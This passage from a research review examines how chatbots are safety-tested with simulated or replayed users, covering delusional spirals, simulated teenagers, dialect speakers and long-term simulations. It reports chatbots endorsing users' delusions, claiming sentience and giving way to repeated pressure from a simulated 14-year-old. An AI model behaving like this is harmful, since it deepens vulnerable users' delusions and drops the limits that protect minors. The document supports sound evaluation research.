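| User on self | × 2.1 | 2.40 |
| Chatbot on self | × 2.6 | 2.52 |

Mehta and colleagues conclude that users cause sharp, brief rises in delusion and that chatbots sustain them. The chatbot's influence on the user outlasts the user's influence on the chatbot, but by the time it is the larger of the two, a single message raises the odds of delusion by only about 10%. The stronger evidence is the chatbot's influence on itself, which, averaged over all its messages, roughly tripled the odds of another delusional reply.

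A version of the model without the chatbot's influence on the user fitted the data much worse. The chatbot's earlier messages therefore help predict what the user will write, even after accounting for the user's own earlier messages. The team acknowledges that this doesn't prove the chatbot changed anyone's mind. A conversation that turns to a favourite theory may produce delusional messages from both sides. The labelling could also create some of the link, because the labelling model was given the three preceding messages. After a delusional reply from the chatbot, it may have labelled an ambiguous "yes" from the user as agreement with the delusion.

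### Checking a simulator against these estimates

A tester could let simulated users talk to a similar chatbot, label the messages with the same tool and fit the same equation. The chatbot would barely influence a simulated user that follows a script, so the first multiplier in the table would be close to 1 instead of 1.7. For a highly suggestible user, it might be 5 or 10. A simulator that recites its delusion from the start would have a baseline far above 4.8%.

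The simulated users should also differ from one another. The strength of the chatbot's influence averaged 1.25, with a standard deviation of 0.62 between people, which implies that some were hardly affected and others were affected about twice as much as average. That spread is uncertain because it was estimated from only 19 people.

This comparison would be useful even though the estimates don't prove causation, because the tester would apply the same method to both sets of conversations. But friends, news and sleepless nights also affect what real people type, while a simulated user has only its profile and the chat. A simulator could also match every estimate while writing unbelievable messages, because the labels don't record style or strength of conviction.

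No published study appears to have compared simulated delusional users directly with these logs, but Dohnány and colleagues' simulation allows a rough comparison. In it, the chatbot's effect on the user (0.374) was almost as large as the user's effect on the chatbot (0.450). In the real logs, the chatbot's immediate effect on the user was less than half the user's immediate effect on the chatbot (0.53 and 1.25). The scales differ, so only the ratios are comparable, but they suggest that the simulated user was too easily influenced relative to the chatbot. The difference in ratios could also arise because the simulation's chatbots had fixed personalities, which made them less responsive than GPT-4o.

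Mehta and colleagues plan to release the labels without the text, which would let others fit the equation without reading anyone's private messages. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* offers a framework for comparing content. Testers can adapt it to a new collection, but they would need the text to do so.

### Replaying the logs to new chatbots

DelusionEval gives chatbots real users' messages, so it doesn't need a simulated user. Moore and colleagues took 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages from 18 people's logs. The chatbot being tested receives an excerpt up to and including one of the user's messages and writes a reply, which GPT-5.1 scores. For the user's next message, the chatbot receives the original transcript, which contains the original chatbot's reply instead of the one it just wrote. An excerpt with ten user messages therefore produces ten replies, each scored separately.

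In one of these tests, the user's message was only "Of course." Gemini 3.1 Pro answered with a map of the "Great Weave", supposedly the original structure of the multiverse.

Anthropic uses the same method, which it calls prefilling, with real conversations about mental health struggles, suicide and self-harm that people shared through its feedback button. It does this to test whether Claude can change course once a conversation has become concerning.

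In DelusionEval, the original chatbots showed delusional behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient, at a rate of 86.2%. The rate was 15.6% for GPT-5.4 and 70% for Grok 4.20, the worst model tested. All the new models did better than the original chatbots on this measure, but so did GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies. Its rate was 50.3% when the team reran it on the same excerpts.

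### Why GPT-4o improved without changing

The main reason is that the team chose the excerpts because the original chatbot behaved badly in them. For each behaviour, they started with the tenth of excerpts in which it was most frequent, widened the search if there were too few, then picked clear examples by hand.

Suppose a chatbot endorses delusions in 30% of its replies, purely at random. If a researcher divides its conversations into excerpts of ten replies and keeps the worst tenth of the excerpts, about 56% of the replies in them will endorse delusions. When the same chatbot answers the same messages again, the rate will fall back to about 30%, because the researcher chose the excerpts for how bad the original replies were, which has no effect on the new ones.

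Moore and colleagues point out that the original products may also have had hidden instructions, memory of other conversations or a different version of GPT-4o, which could have made the original replies worse than the rerun. But selection better explains one result. The team chose some excerpts because the original chatbot had discouraged violence in them. In those excerpts, the original chatbot discouraged violence in 19.1% of its replies, compared with 7.2% in the rerun. A more harmful original product should have discouraged violence less often than the rerun, whereas selection explains why good behaviour became rarer too. This evidence is thin, because it comes from 20 excerpts and four people, and the rate for discouraging self-harm barely changed.

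The original transcripts are therefore a poor baseline for measuring progress. GPT-5.4's rate of delusional behaviour is 71 percentage points lower than in those transcripts, but only 35 points lower than in the rerun of GPT-4o. The smaller drop is still a large improvement.

### The effect of a longer history

Moore and colleagues also gave GPT-5.4 more of the conversation before each excerpt. It failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies when given the excerpt alone, and in 41.1% when given 350 earlier messages as well. Across the behaviours in each category, an extra 100 messages was associated with a rise of about four percentage points in delusional behaviour and a fall of about four points in discouraging harm. These figures account for how often the earlier replies had shown the same behaviour, so GPT-5.4 wasn't just imitating them.

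The rise from 30.0% to 41.1% may be partly due to a change in the sample. Only excerpts from late in a long conversation have 350 messages before them, so the second figure leaves out many of the excerpts counted in the first. The self-harm excerpts come from just six people, and a few of those people may account for most of the excerpts that remain. The team published a check that keeps the set of excerpts constant for delusional behaviour and for discouraging violence, but not for self-harm.

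GPT-5.4's rate of 41.1% covers every reply in an excerpt, so a chatbot that responded well to a suicidal disclosure and then answered an unrelated question would fail on the second reply. The rate therefore does not mean that GPT-5.4 ignored four in ten suicidal disclosures.

Still, if chatbots get worse over hundreds of messages, the simulated tests of delusion described above end too early to detect most of the decline. The 350 added messages equal about 175 turns, and none of those tests ran for more than 34.

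### Replay or simulation

The great advantage of replay is that a real person in trouble wrote the messages. However, the team's software replaced names with invented ones, so one user is looking forward to "a Angela Crane cruise". A chatbot could infer from such oddities that it is being tested, though they are minor compared with the faults of simulated prose.

The more serious drawback is that the user can't react to the new replies. If GPT-5.4 gently questions a belief, the user's next message is still the one written in response to GPT-4o, which had praised the belief. Like a fixed script, replay can't show whether a good reply would have helped.

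Replay also tests a chatbot in conversations it might never have had. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) describes the same problem in training, where learning from recorded histories ignores how a new system would change the histories that follow. Suppose a chatbot endorses delusions in 30% of replies once a conversation is delusional and in 2% otherwise. A replay of delusional excerpts would measure a rate of 30%. If only a tenth of its own conversations with the same people would have become delusional, the rate in use would be about 5%. Replay can also make a chatbot look safer than it is, if the chatbot handles established delusions well but tends to start new ones.

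*TurnFlow* (2026) measured the effect of replay on ordinary tasks. Chatbots passed 32.5% of the tests when they wrote only the last reply to a fixed history, and 35.0% when they faced a fixed sequence of user messages. They passed more often with a simulated user who reacted to their replies. A chatbot can fail a replay because the user's next message no longer fits the conversation. The comparison doesn't show which method is more accurate, since the reactive user was itself a language model.

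Replaying real conversations is the better way to test how a chatbot responds to someone already deep in a delusional spiral. Simulation is needed to study whether a chatbot leads people into a spiral or helps them out of one, but the results depend on invented user reactions. Chen compared simulated reactions with real ones in sales conversations, one message at a time.

*SWE-WhatIf* (2026) is a study of programmers who use coding agents. Its simulators write three consecutive user messages between the agent's recorded replies, and a judge compares all three with what the real user wrote, so small errors have some chance to build up. The study also replays each session with one agent that repeats the actions the real user objected to and another that avoids them, to see whether the session goes better with the second.

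A similar test for delusions would begin with a real log and continue it with two chatbots, one endorsing the belief and one questioning it. The logs could help check how the simulated user responds to endorsement, but there is no comparable estimate for questioning. Mehta and colleagues modelled only what follows endorsement, and say that research on refusals and corrections is still needed. Outside researchers can apply to see the text of 725 excerpts under Stanford University's *DelusionEval Controlled Data Use Agreement* (2026). The agreement allows only non-commercial research, which may rule out routine product testing by the companies whose chatbots these people used.

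## Simulated teenagers, dialect speakers and people with low literacy

Testers studying how a chatbot treats distressed teenagers have few real conversations to replay. *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (Murali, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025) reports that no large collection of conversations between children and AI exists. Testers therefore simulate young users, or leave them out, as early versions of VERA-MH did. A model can easily type in lower case and drop apostrophes, but it is much harder to tell whether it misunderstands, trusts and holds back as a 14-year-old would. Simulated dialect speakers and simulated patients who know little about medicine raise the same problem.

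### Copying a conversation and changing the teenager's reply

The most detailed test of this kind is *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, November 2026). Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about people aged 13 to 17, and the researchers expanded these into 983 variants. They ran the variants with 18 chatbots, producing 32,555 conversations of up to 20 turns. In about half of the conversations, they also told the chatbot that the user was a teenager and that it should put safety first.

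Each scenario has an opening message and a series of checkpoints, such as a fact to reveal or a trusted adult who turns out to be unavailable. Between checkpoints, the model playing the teenager writes whatever fits the chatbot's last reply.

The conversation runs normally until the chatbot does something that a teenager could respond to in different ways. For example, it declines to tell a 16-year-old whether they have post-traumatic stress disorder. The program then copies the conversation and continues each copy separately. The teenager accepts the refusal in one copy, rephrases the request in another, and applies emotional pressure in a third. If the chatbot suggests outside help, the teenager agrees in one copy and declines in another. If it asks about something the teenager hasn't mentioned, the teenager may say it plainly, tell part of it, hint at it or deny it.

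The copies share the same history, so unlike in real logs, the only planned difference between them is how the teenager responds. The table shows how many percentage points pushing back added to the failure rate.

| What the chatbot should not do | No added instructions | Instructions about teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Help with dangerous substance use | +11.9 | +4.0 |
| Diagnose a mental health condition | +11.8 | +9.9 |
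| Give personal medication advice | +9.7 | +7.7 |
| Diagnose a physical condition | +7.3 | +4.5 |

Without the added instructions, failures on the first three limits rose for more than 80% of the chatbots. Declining outside help raised failures on emotional dependence by 17.6 points without the instructions but by only 1.6 points with them.

Pushing back in this test mostly means asking again. In one printed conversation, a simulated 14-year-old keeps asking GPT-5.6 Luna to say "I love you", and on the seventh request it replies with just those words. A teenager who keeps asking gives the chatbot more opportunities to fail than one who accepts the first refusal, so some of the increase comes from the number of requests rather than their tone. The result shows that persistence can weaken a chatbot's limits, but the test doesn't measure how many teenagers would ask seven times.

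Some of the failures are also mild. GPT-6.1 Sol told a frightened 13-year-old that swollen lymph nodes cause neck lumps much more often than cancer does, but still urged an examination. The judge counted this as a diagnosis, though some clinicians might consider it a good answer.

The overall failure rates were 43.3% without the instructions and 24.9% with them. These are not shares of conversations, because a chatbot fails a criterion in a scenario if it fails in any of about nine variants. As with extra turns in SIM-VAIL, more variants make at least one failure more likely. The failure rates without the instructions were much lower in the matched variants, at 19.9% where the teenager accepted help and 23.7% where the teenager declined it.

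### Who judged the teenagers realistic

Mock and colleagues tried seven models in the role of the teenager and chose two finalists, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each finalist played the teenager in five conversations. Four clinicians, who didn't know which model was which, rated the conversations, giving 12 ratings to each model. They rated Terra very realistic 7 times and mostly realistic 5 times. They rated Mini very realistic 4 times, mostly realistic 7 times and mixed once.

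The team chose Terra, but these ratings give little evidence that either model was more realistic. If the two were equally realistic, chance would produce a gap this large about two times in five, even if all the ratings were independent. The ratings weren't independent, because two or three clinicians rated each conversation. They suggest that neither model was obviously bad, but five conversations are too few to establish how Terra performed in more than 32,000.

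Ten clinicians also rated the teenager's realism in another 30 conversations, but neither the paper nor its appendix reports the results. No teenagers rated the messages' realism, which Mock and colleagues list as a limitation. Earlier research with adolescents did influence the scoring rules, so young people had some say in what counts as harm.

### How other tests make a model act like a child

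Murali and colleagues simulated four age groups by changing the randomness of the wording, the maximum message length and the vocabulary. They took the vocabulary from CHILDES, a database of children's recorded speech. They then compared the simulated children with the same database and found no significant differences in sentence length, variety of words or grammatical complexity. Sentences averaged 4.2 words or word parts for the youngest simulated group and 4.1 for real children.

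This is a rare comparison with children's own language, but the team had already used the same database to choose the words. The database contains speech, which may differ from what a child types to a chatbot. The settings control how the simulated child expresses itself, not how it thinks. The team intended the length limit to stop the simulated child from keeping track of a long conversation, but the limit applies only to what the model writes, so it can still read as much as before. Murali and colleagues say they aimed for plausibility, not fidelity.

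The chatbots' average safety score was 0.715 with children aged 6 to 8 and 0.797 with those aged 9 to 11. The scoring rules also changed with age. For example, a chatbot saying "meet up" counted as high-risk for the youngest group but neutral for the oldest, so the lower score doesn't show that simpler language made the chatbots less safe.

Rath, Shrawgi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Safety for Children*, had GPT-4 invent 560 children from a list of personality adjectives and interests. A lightly restricted Mistral model then played each child for five turns. Of the conversations about sexual content, 75.4% of those with simulated children included a harmful reply, compared with 16.7% of those with simulated adults. But GPT-4 invented new characters and tasks for the adults, so the two groups may have asked for different things. The team didn't compare its simulated children with real ones.

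KORA, a child-safety benchmark, defines its age groups by how children reason. It describes children of 7 to 9 as concrete thinkers who trust authority, and teenagers as more independent but subject to emotional intensity and social pressure. GPT-4o drafts the scenarios, and in the standard version DeepSeek V3.2 plays the child for three turns. That leaves little time for the child's trust in the chatbot to grow or affect what the child does. KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most* reports that 47% of 1,144 conversations with 11 apps failed, but acknowledges that the team can't be sure its simulated child talks to AI as real children do.

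Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, came closer to children's real concerns. They based their questions on online posts in which parents, teachers and childcare workers described what children ask, then rewrote them in simple language. For longer conversations, a model played a child aged 7 to 11. They suppressed the model's internal activity associated with refusing, and found no refusals in 500 messages. Three annotators judged 70% of 100 sampled questions clearly childlike, 26% childlike with minor issues and 4% not childlike.

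Their most useful result for simulation is that chatbots scored higher when it was more obvious that the user was a child. For example, one version of a question was just "Is it okay to lie if it makes someone happy?", while another began with a story about a school friend's drawing. Across 500 such pairs, hints of this kind raised the chatbots' average score by 0.89 on a scale of 1 to 5. Stating the child's age raised it by a further 0.78. Herlin, in *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety*, similarly reports an average gain of 26 points on KORA's benchmark when the chatbot was told the user's age.

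Exaggerated childishness can therefore make a chatbot look safer than it is. A simulated child who keeps mentioning school and mum gives the chatbot repeated cues that the user is young and that it should be careful, while a real child may type a question that could have come from anyone.

### One simulated customer for every kind of English

*Lost in Simulation* compares a single simulated customer with people who speak different varieties of English. The team recruited speakers of Standard American English and African American Vernacular English in three age groups, and young adults in India, Kenya and Nigeria. Most groups had about 40 people, and each person completed four of 18 shopping tasks with a GPT-4o agent.

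GPT-4o had already played the customer five times in each task. The team used those results to choose three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, from no successes in five attempts to five out of five. They then calculated a calibration error for each group of people:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i\,\left|s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{simulated}}\right|$$

Here $s_i$ is the agent's success rate at level $i$, and $w_i$ is the share of human conversations at that level. For example, the 30.8-point gap for Americans at the hardest level has a weight of about one sixth, so it adds about 5 points to their total error of 15.1.

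| Group | Agent's success with people | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

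The gap in success between the two American groups was statistically significant after adjusting for age, education and experience with AI, but the differences between countries were not. Among Americans aged 55 and over, the gap was 19 points, though that age group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English.

Message length and politeness don't explain the gap. Speakers of the two American varieties wrote messages of similar length (12.6 and 12.4 words) and used polite expressions in a similar share of turns (19.1% and 19.7%). Yet the agent took the right action with the wrong details in 25.2% of tasks for the first group and 39.0% for the second. The team didn't measure grammar or other dialect features, so it's unclear from the study whether the agent misread them. Still, a simulator could match people on length and politeness and miss a large difference in how well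 the agent serves the two groups.

Part of the calibration error would appear even with a perfect simulator, for the same reason that GPT-4o improved when rerun on DelusionEval's excerpts. The same five attempts determined both a task's difficulty level and its simulated success rate, and a task with a 15% chance of success will fail all five attempts 44% of the time and be placed in the hardest level. *Lost in Simulation* therefore probably exaggerates how much simulation underestimates success on the hardest tasks. This doesn't affect the difference in success between the American groups, since both drew on the same tasks.

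Changing only the model that played the customer also changed the agent's success rate. On all 115 retail tasks, the GPT-4o agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The team notes that Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have seen the tasks in training. Even so, the shift of almost nine points is about as large as the effects of pushing back in SAFE-Teen, which used one simulator throughout. SAFE-Teen compares copies of the same conversation, which protects its figures if the simulator is equally easy or hard in every copy, but not if it pushes back more forcefully than teenagers do.

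### Patients who use simpler words

Shawon and colleagues directly tested the effect of wording in their antidepressant chatbot study. The simulator finds the relevant fact in the patient's record, rewords it to suit the patient's health literacy, and uses it in an answer. A patient with limited health literacy uses slang, fillers and vague quantities, and might mention "my morning pill" where a proficient patient says "fluoxetine, 20 milligrams daily".

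The chatbot's best guess at the medical term was correct for 47.6% of facts from patients with limited health literacy, 69.6% from those with functional literacy and 81.9% from proficient ones. Its recommendations were also less accurate for patients with limited literacy, with an F1 score of 0.48 compared with 0.73 for proficient patients.

This is a convincing stress test, because someone could easily call an antidepressant a pill for their nerves. The size of the gap among real patients is less certain. Two annotators, one with a psychology degree and one a nurse, could usually tell which style a simulated patient was meant to have, but this shows only that the styles differ. Shawon and colleagues plan a trial but haven't yet compared the simulated conversations with those of real patients.

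The simulated patients also differ only in how they express what they know. A real patient with limited health literacy may not know what a pill is for, misunderstand the question, or agree to advice that made no sense to them. The study's accuracy check would count a confused answer about a diagnosis as a fault in the simulator. By that check, 98.4% of the facts from simulated patients with limited literacy were accurate. Keeping their knowledge the same helps to isolate the effect of wording, but the 34-point gap therefore leaves out any harm from misunderstanding.

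PatientSim, another simulator that Shawon and colleagues describe, has separate settings for language proficiency, recall of medical history and confusion. This is a better design because a tester can simulate an articulate patient who has misunderstood everything, or one who spells badly but knows exactly which medicines they take. Each setting would still need checking against real people.

### Misunderstanding, trust and silence

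A transcript often doesn't show whether the user understood. A 13-year-old who reads "probably a swollen lymph node" may type "ok thanks" whether they think they don't need a doctor or are about to ask for an appointment. Clinicians check for this with teach-back, asking patients to repeat the advice in their own words. Researchers could ask real and simulated users to do the same after reading identical chatbot replies, then compare their mistakes. They could also test trust by asking what each user would do next. None of these studies used teach-back or asked users what they would do next.

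Silence is also difficult to simulate. Mock and colleagues note that adolescents often fear that what they tell a professional will get back to their parents. In SAFE-Teen, a simulated teenager who hints at a fact or denies it is supposed to reveal it later, and the team checked that this happened. The test therefore covers delayed disclosure but not a secret kept to the end. This may partly explain why failure rates depended less on how much the teenager disclosed than on whether the teenager pushed back or declined help.

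The simulated teenagers also explain their reluctance. The one with the neck lump tells the chatbot that their parents have dismissed the worry before, which lets the chatbot suggest another adult. A real teenager might stop answering questions about their parents without saying why.

### Stereotypes

A model told to play a member of a group may play a stereotype of that group, and the profile it is given may encourage this. Rath and colleagues include cognitive impairment as a personality trait, and their negative adjectives for it are "incapable", "incompetent" and "uneducated". These words convey a low opinion of a child but don't describe what the child would find hard to understand.

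A stereotype can also affect a simulated user's choices without showing in the language. In another experiment, the *Lost in Simulation* team gave the simulated customer a local first name and a home in Mumbai, Nairobi or Lagos. The team saw no obvious stereotypes in the conversations, but the calibration error fell by 7.9 points for India, rose by 8.6 for Kenya and barely changed for Nigeria. Some of this may be chance, because the team sorted the tasks into new difficulty levels each time, and a task that succeeds half the time would change level in about three out of four repeats. These results give no sign that naming a country reliably makes a simulated user more like the people who live there.

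People from the same country may disagree about what is typical of it. Arif and colleagues asked three Nigerian annotators which of two chatbot replies better suited a child in Nigeria, or whether the two were equally good. The annotators' rate of agreement was 0.33, compared with 0.62 in China.

Leaving group membership out of the profile avoids an explicit stereotype but doesn't make the simulated user neutral. The simulated customer in *Lost in Simulation* had no stated dialect or nationality, and its results were closest to those of people who speak Standard American English. KORA's code instead assigns race and family income separately, in proportions based on the US census. This prevents the model from making every child of one race poor, but it also makes race and income unrelated, so children who face both poverty and discrimination may be too rare.

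Herlin asks AI companies to share anonymised data on how children use their products. Testers could use the data to compare simulated children with real ones on the spelling, length and subject matter of their messages, and on how long they persist after a refusal. Researchers would still have to ask children what they misunderstood or decided not to mention.

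## Weeks of use, life offline and a changing state of mind

A person can leave different things unsaid from one conversation to the next, but most simulated tests cover only one conversation, usually 10 to 20 turns in one sitting. *SIM-UT* (2026) had simulated users put medical questions to triage chatbots for up to ten turns, and they mostly left early when they were satisfied. By contrast, the 19 people whose delusional conversations Moore and colleagues studied averaged about 20,600 messages each, counting both sides, or roughly 10,000 turns. Excluding one very long log, the average is still about 15,000 messages.

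The median conversation in those logs had 14 messages, so a ten-turn test is about as long as one typical conversation. It leaves out all the earlier conversations and the days between them.

### What a transcript leaves out

*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why the time span matters. A user who shows signs of mental distress ten times in one conversation may only be curious about the subject, but the same signs spread over ten weekly conversations may point to a more dangerous pattern, even though the amount of text is about the same.

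A chat log also rarely shows whether someone slept, stopped taking medication, missed work, fell out with the friend who used to argue with their theories, or spent hours on forums that support the same belief. Any of these could explain why the person returns to the chat more convinced. In most simulations the chatbot is the only outside influence, so a tester can easily attribute every change to it.

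In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a viewpoint article in *JMIR Mental Health*, Morrin and colleagues (2026) argue that safety tests should assess the whole course of a conversation instead of its last reply. Many of the tests they discuss score only one reply, and the multi-turn ones run for 5 to 40 turns, while harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. They recommend scoring every turn and checking short tests against much longer ones. SIM-VAIL and some other recent tests already score every turn, so the criticism about last replies applies less to them. A 40-turn evaluation that OpenAI published in October 2025 shows the benefit of assessing the whole conversation. The August version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as the conversation grew longer, while the October version was more stable.

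Morrin and colleagues also point out that people in very different states of mind can write similar messages, a problem that longer tests can't solve. Someone who claims to have found a hidden pattern in the news may be calm and open to objections, or may have been awake for three days and be unable to consider that they are wrong. The patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say least, and someone whose messages make little sense may be no danger to anyone.

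The article therefore proposes asking people after a conversation how certain they feel, whether they would consider contrary evidence and how strongly they want to continue, then finding out how they slept. The warning also means that a model could reproduce a real person's messages exactly but give the simulated user the wrong state of mind. That mistake would affect how the simulated user responds to the next reply, because the calm person and the sleepless one would react to it differently.

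### Ways to represent change

The simplest way to simulate a changing state of mind is to schedule it, as *Lost in Delusion* does with its phases of distress. The simulated user then declines in the same way with every chatbot, regardless of how the chatbot responds.

Checkpoints, which Mock and colleagues used in SAFE-Teen, are more flexible. The simulated teenager's wording adapts to the chatbot, but the tester still decides in advance which facts the teenager has to reveal.

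Other simulators keep a state hidden from the chatbot. In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, each simulated patient with an alcohol problem has ten scores from 1 to 5, including hopelessness, craving and feeling like a burden. After every message from the AI therapist, the model playing the patient interprets the message in light of the patient's beliefs, updates the scores and writes down a reason for the change. It then chooses a way of coping and writes the patient's answer.

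The hidden state can also be a thought. *LifeSide* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) has the model write what the user is thinking and then cut it down to what someone with that personality would say aloud. The woman with the landlord might think that the rent won't matter after this month, but type only that the email looks fine. A judge who can read the thought can check whether the chatbot responded to her unspoken distress, but may also fault the chatbot for missing something that none of her messages revealed.

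Some simulators also generate what happens between sessions. In the alcohol study, the model writes a journal of the patient's week, revises the ten scores and determines whether anything bad happened, such as a relapse, quitting treatment or suicide. This gives the patient a life offline, but its events reflect a language model's estimate of what is plausible.

### How an update rule can decide the result

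In the alcohol study's example, a patient believes that their suffering is permanent. The therapist suggests giving up alcohol completely, which the patient takes as an impossible demand. The patient's hopelessness score rises from 4 to 5, and they answer, "Easier said than done." One step is a quarter of the scale's range, and the patient is now at the top, so the score can't rise further even if the therapist's next message is far worse.

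The team checked the scores by having the simulated patients fill in clinical questionnaires. Their answers on hopelessness correlated at 0.97 with their starting scores. But the prompt contained those scores, so the result shows that the model can match its answers to a score it is given, but not that a clumsy suggestion should raise that score from 4 to 5.

An invented rule shows how much depends on the size of the step. Let $h$ be hopelessness, and let each helpful reply lower it by $a$ and each unhelpful reply raise it by $b$. If a chatbot gives six helpful and four unhelpful replies in a session, then

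$$h_{\text{after}} = h_{\text{before}} - 6a + 4b$$

The table starts at 3 and applies this to four weekly sessions with the same mix of replies.

| Assumption | After one session | After four sessions |
|---|---|---|
| $a = 0.1$, $b = 0.2$ | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| The same, but half of any change fades before the next session | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| $a = 0.2$, $b = 0.2$ | 2.6 | 1.4 |

The chatbot's replies are equally good in every row, but a tester who chose the first rule would report that the chatbot makes people steadily more hopeless, while one who chose the last would report that it helps them. In the middle row, hopelessness would never rise above 3.4 however long the test ran, so whether harm accumulates or levels off depends on an assumption about the days between sessions.

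When a language model updates the scores, these assumptions still exist, but nobody has written them down. They also affect later events, because the alcohol study links hopelessness to suicide, self-harm and quitting treatment. The study paired 30 simulated patients with each of six conditions, including a deliberately abusive therapist and a self-help booklet. Four sessions per pairing would have made 720 sessions, but the study reports 369 because patients who quit or died had no more. All 30 patients of the abusive therapist quit after the first session. This is good evidence that the simulated patients react to cruelty, but not that they leave ordinary chatbots as often as people would.

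Nine raters gave the journals and bad events 4.27 out of 5 for making clinical sense, their highest score on any question. But every case they reviewed came from a first session, so the ratings don't cover how patients developed over the following weeks.

### Scores that never move

A simulated user's hidden state is useful only if it responds to what the chatbot does. In October, Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *UXBench Pro* by having models continue real users' conversations with a Chinese AI assistant. At each turn, the simulated user wrote a message, chose whether to stay or leave, and rated four things from 1 to 5: progress towards the goal, emotional fit, how easy the reply was to take in, and whether the assistant interacted in the way the user wanted.

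With a plain five-point scale, all four ratings stayed at their first value in 8.2% of sessions for DeepSeek-v4-Flash, 26% for GPT-5.2 and 82% for Hunyuan-3. Other models used a scale that described each score, and they had to give brief evidence before rating. A 3 for progress, for example, meant partial progress with a key step missing. All four ratings stayed the same in at most 5.7% of these models' sessions. Because different models used the two scales, the comparison can't show how much the descriptions helped.

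A rating that never changes may be right, since a real user may be equally content throughout a short chat, and a rating that does change may move in the wrong direction. Hong and colleagues had no ratings from the real users for comparison. They caution that agreement between a simulated user's ratings and its behaviour, both produced by the same model, doesn't validate the ratings. In their data, the average rating for progress was 4.0 on ordinary turns but 2.3 when the simulated user did something negative, such as disliking a reply.

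The team could still use the real conversations to compare repetition, the habit that VERA-MH's clinicians found least realistic. GPT-5.2's repetition rate was more than 0.18 above that of real users, but Claude Opus 4.8's was within 0.01 of it, so excessive repetition is not a fault of every model. Hunyuan-3 came closest to real users' style, but its ratings froze most often, so a tester who checked only style would have chosen the simulator whose state responded least. The team had screened out conversations about self-harm, so the results may differ for people in crisis.

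### Simulations that last for months

Most simulators still cover only a few sessions, according to Mitchell and colleagues. In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 sessions per user, based on chat histories from 22 people who had each used a chatbot for at least six months. One model condensed each history into stages of the person's life, and another played the person going through those stages. Halfway through the simulation, a script introduced a crisis involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or anxiety.

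In one version, the simulated user later returned to the crisis one to three times. Each return had a 50% chance of showing recovery, a 20% chance of stalling, a 20% chance of mixed progress and hopelessness, and a 10% chance of the user claiming to be fine while still showing distress. The chatbot's replies didn't affect these odds, so the study can't show whether good support helps someone recover. Min and colleagues say their results describe how assistants behave, not how users do.

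The probabilities assigned to the paths still affect the chatbot's overall score. After a stall, 18.4% of its advice came too early for the user's state, compared with 10.1% after recovery, 7.7% after mixed progress and 3.4% after a false claim of being fine. If each path produced the same amount of advice, the weighted average would be about 10.6%. Swapping the probabilities of stalling and recovery would raise it to about 13.1%, even though the chatbot hadn't changed. The team warns that these probabilities don't estimate how often people follow each path.

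Reviewers who didn't know that some messages were real judged 87.9% of the simulated messages and 88.0% of the real ones to be faithful to the person's description. This is a strong result for single messages, but it doesn't show whether session 50 follows believably from session 10. The 14,256 simulations are also based on only 22 people, with 648 simulations each.

LifeSide covers two to three years in the lives of 2,000 invented people, with an average of 57 sessions each. Pressures such as money trouble or exams continue in the background and change how much past events matter to the person. Each session averages 15 user turns, so the histories are long because they contain many sessions. A separate model wrote the chatbot's side of these histories, so the chatbot under test reads about years it could not influence. It converses with the simulated user only in the emotional support part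 of the test. Wu and colleagues leave comparison with real companion conversations to future work.

*LifeSim* (2026) generates sequences of life events and avoids real long-term chat logs to protect privacy. Its events scored 97.0 to 98.9 for naturalness, logical consistency and fit with the person, but a plain version without the team's method scored 95.0 to 97.7. Ratings this high make it hard to tell a good simulator from an ordinary one. In *E2Sim*, Gong, Yin and colleagues (2026) connect people's changing states to a shared world, where an action can have delayed consequences. They also measure whether events follow coherently and whether the simulated life keeps developing. These measures could detect incoherence, but a coherent simulated life may still be unlike a real one.

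Tests of companion chatbots may cover several stages of a crisis without following the same simulated user from one stage to the next. Liao and colleagues simulated separate conversations for each stage, so their results can't show how a friendship with the chatbot in the first week affects what a person tells it in the sixth.

Researchers have followed real users for long enough to provide a comparison. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), people talked to a study chatbot over four weeks, and the team compared their responses to it with their responses to their own AI companions. Mitchell and colleagues list other studies of three to twelve weeks that measured outcomes such as loneliness, intimacy and dependence. A tester could give simulated users the same chatbot, schedule and questionnaires, then compare the changes in their answers with those of the real users. None of these multi-session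 simulations appears to have been checked this way. The human data would be imperfect too, because participants drop out and may behave differently when they know researchers are recording them.

### When the simulator changes instead of the person

The longer a simulation runs, the more likely the model is to play the part badly. Mitchell and colleagues warn that simulated lives become less realistic over long periods, and that simulators have trouble keeping a personality stable while circumstances change. A simulated user might forget that she has a sister, or grow more agreeable as the conversation fills with the chatbot's polite prose. The growing agreeableness is plausible because Jeong and colleagues found that the user's role weakens inside the model over a conversation. One rater in the alcohol study complained that "two AI just got stuck in a loop with one another".

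Over a long test, a model playing a vulnerable user can drift out of character, and this drift can look like recovery. If the simulated user refuses help in week one and accepts it in week six, the user may have come to trust the chatbot, or the model playing the user may have slipped back into acting like a helpful assistant.

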